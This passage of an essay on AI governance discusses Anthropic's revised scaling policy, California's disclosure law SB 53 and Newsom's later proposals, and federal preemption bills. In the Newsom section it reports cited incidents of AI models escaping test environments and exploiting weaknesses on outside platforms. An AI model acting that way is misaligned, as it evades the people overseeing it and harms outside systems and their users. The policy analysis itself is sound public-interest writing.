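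People disagree about how firm the commitment to pause had been. A footnote in the earlier policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky wrote that the company could always revise the policy, but accepted that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies' policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

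Williams and Freund viewed the new policy negatively at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest account of the constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the new risk reports. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without publishing similar reports.

The change still looks mostly like a weakening of Anthropic's commitments, though the point about honesty is fair. Anthropic learned that its tests couldn't measure its thresholds, which is a good reason to redesign them, but it didn't claim to have learned that the risks were smaller. It dropped the commitment to pause because being the only company to keep it had become too great a disadvantage. Anthropic can now take a risk even if a report has judged it unacceptable.

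### Disclosure first or standards first

*Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer and a group of specialists wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach California takes in SB 53. AI changes so fast that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce the evidence that would let legislators act well. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and the state checks what they disclose.

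The argument is strongest where nobody knows the right rule. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 thresholds into law, it would now be enforcing tests that the company says can't give a clear result. Published frameworks also make it easier for outsiders to compare companies. Wang and colleagues had to rely on scattered documents to do this.

But disclosure produces good evidence only if someone can check it. Singer's group says that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also wants the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors. (One of the group's members has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that handles incident reports.)

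Critics object that disclosure still lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Most of that risk falls on people outside the company, so companies will tend to accept too much. Anthropic's current policy partly supports this objection. It recommends that third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate, ideally for all the leading developers at once.

In 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. In September he ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws and convened experts to propose further changes.

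*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations announced on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and companies would need verified shutdown procedures. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

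State standards would solve the problem of companies A and B, because both would have to meet the same limit. The recommendations also bring back the independent checks in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier, and add a power for the state itself to order a shutdown. Newsom's position has changed a great deal, plausibly because of the incidents. This sequence supports treating disclosure as a first step, although the incidents that changed the debate might have become public without SB 53.

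The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. Legislators will still have to decide how dangerous a model may be. If they take the limits from existing company frameworks, the standards could be close to current practice, as the first *Salmonella* limits for chicken plants were.

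### Attempts to override state laws

Congress could override much of this. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that says states should not regulate AI development. Its reason, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, is that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This argument has some merit, since a model trained in one state is available in all of them, but it supports passing a federal safety law rather than having no rules in the meantime.

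In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Those laws include California's on training data and on labelling AI-generated content, according to a list from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could also override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

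The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements varying by developer size. Nat Purser of the AI auditing institute AVERI praised the bill's narrower override of state law and stronger audits in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would require more than SB 53 on audits but less on whistleblowers.

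A Senate draft could go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

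Such a law could be stricter than anything the states have passed, but the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. If negotiations weakened the blocking power but kept the override of state laws, federal law would set both the minimum and the maximum requirements, as it does for meat plants. In November Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states could exceed. Klobuchar wants any agreement to make developers work with government experts to test their models, but negotiators still disagree about who would run the tests.
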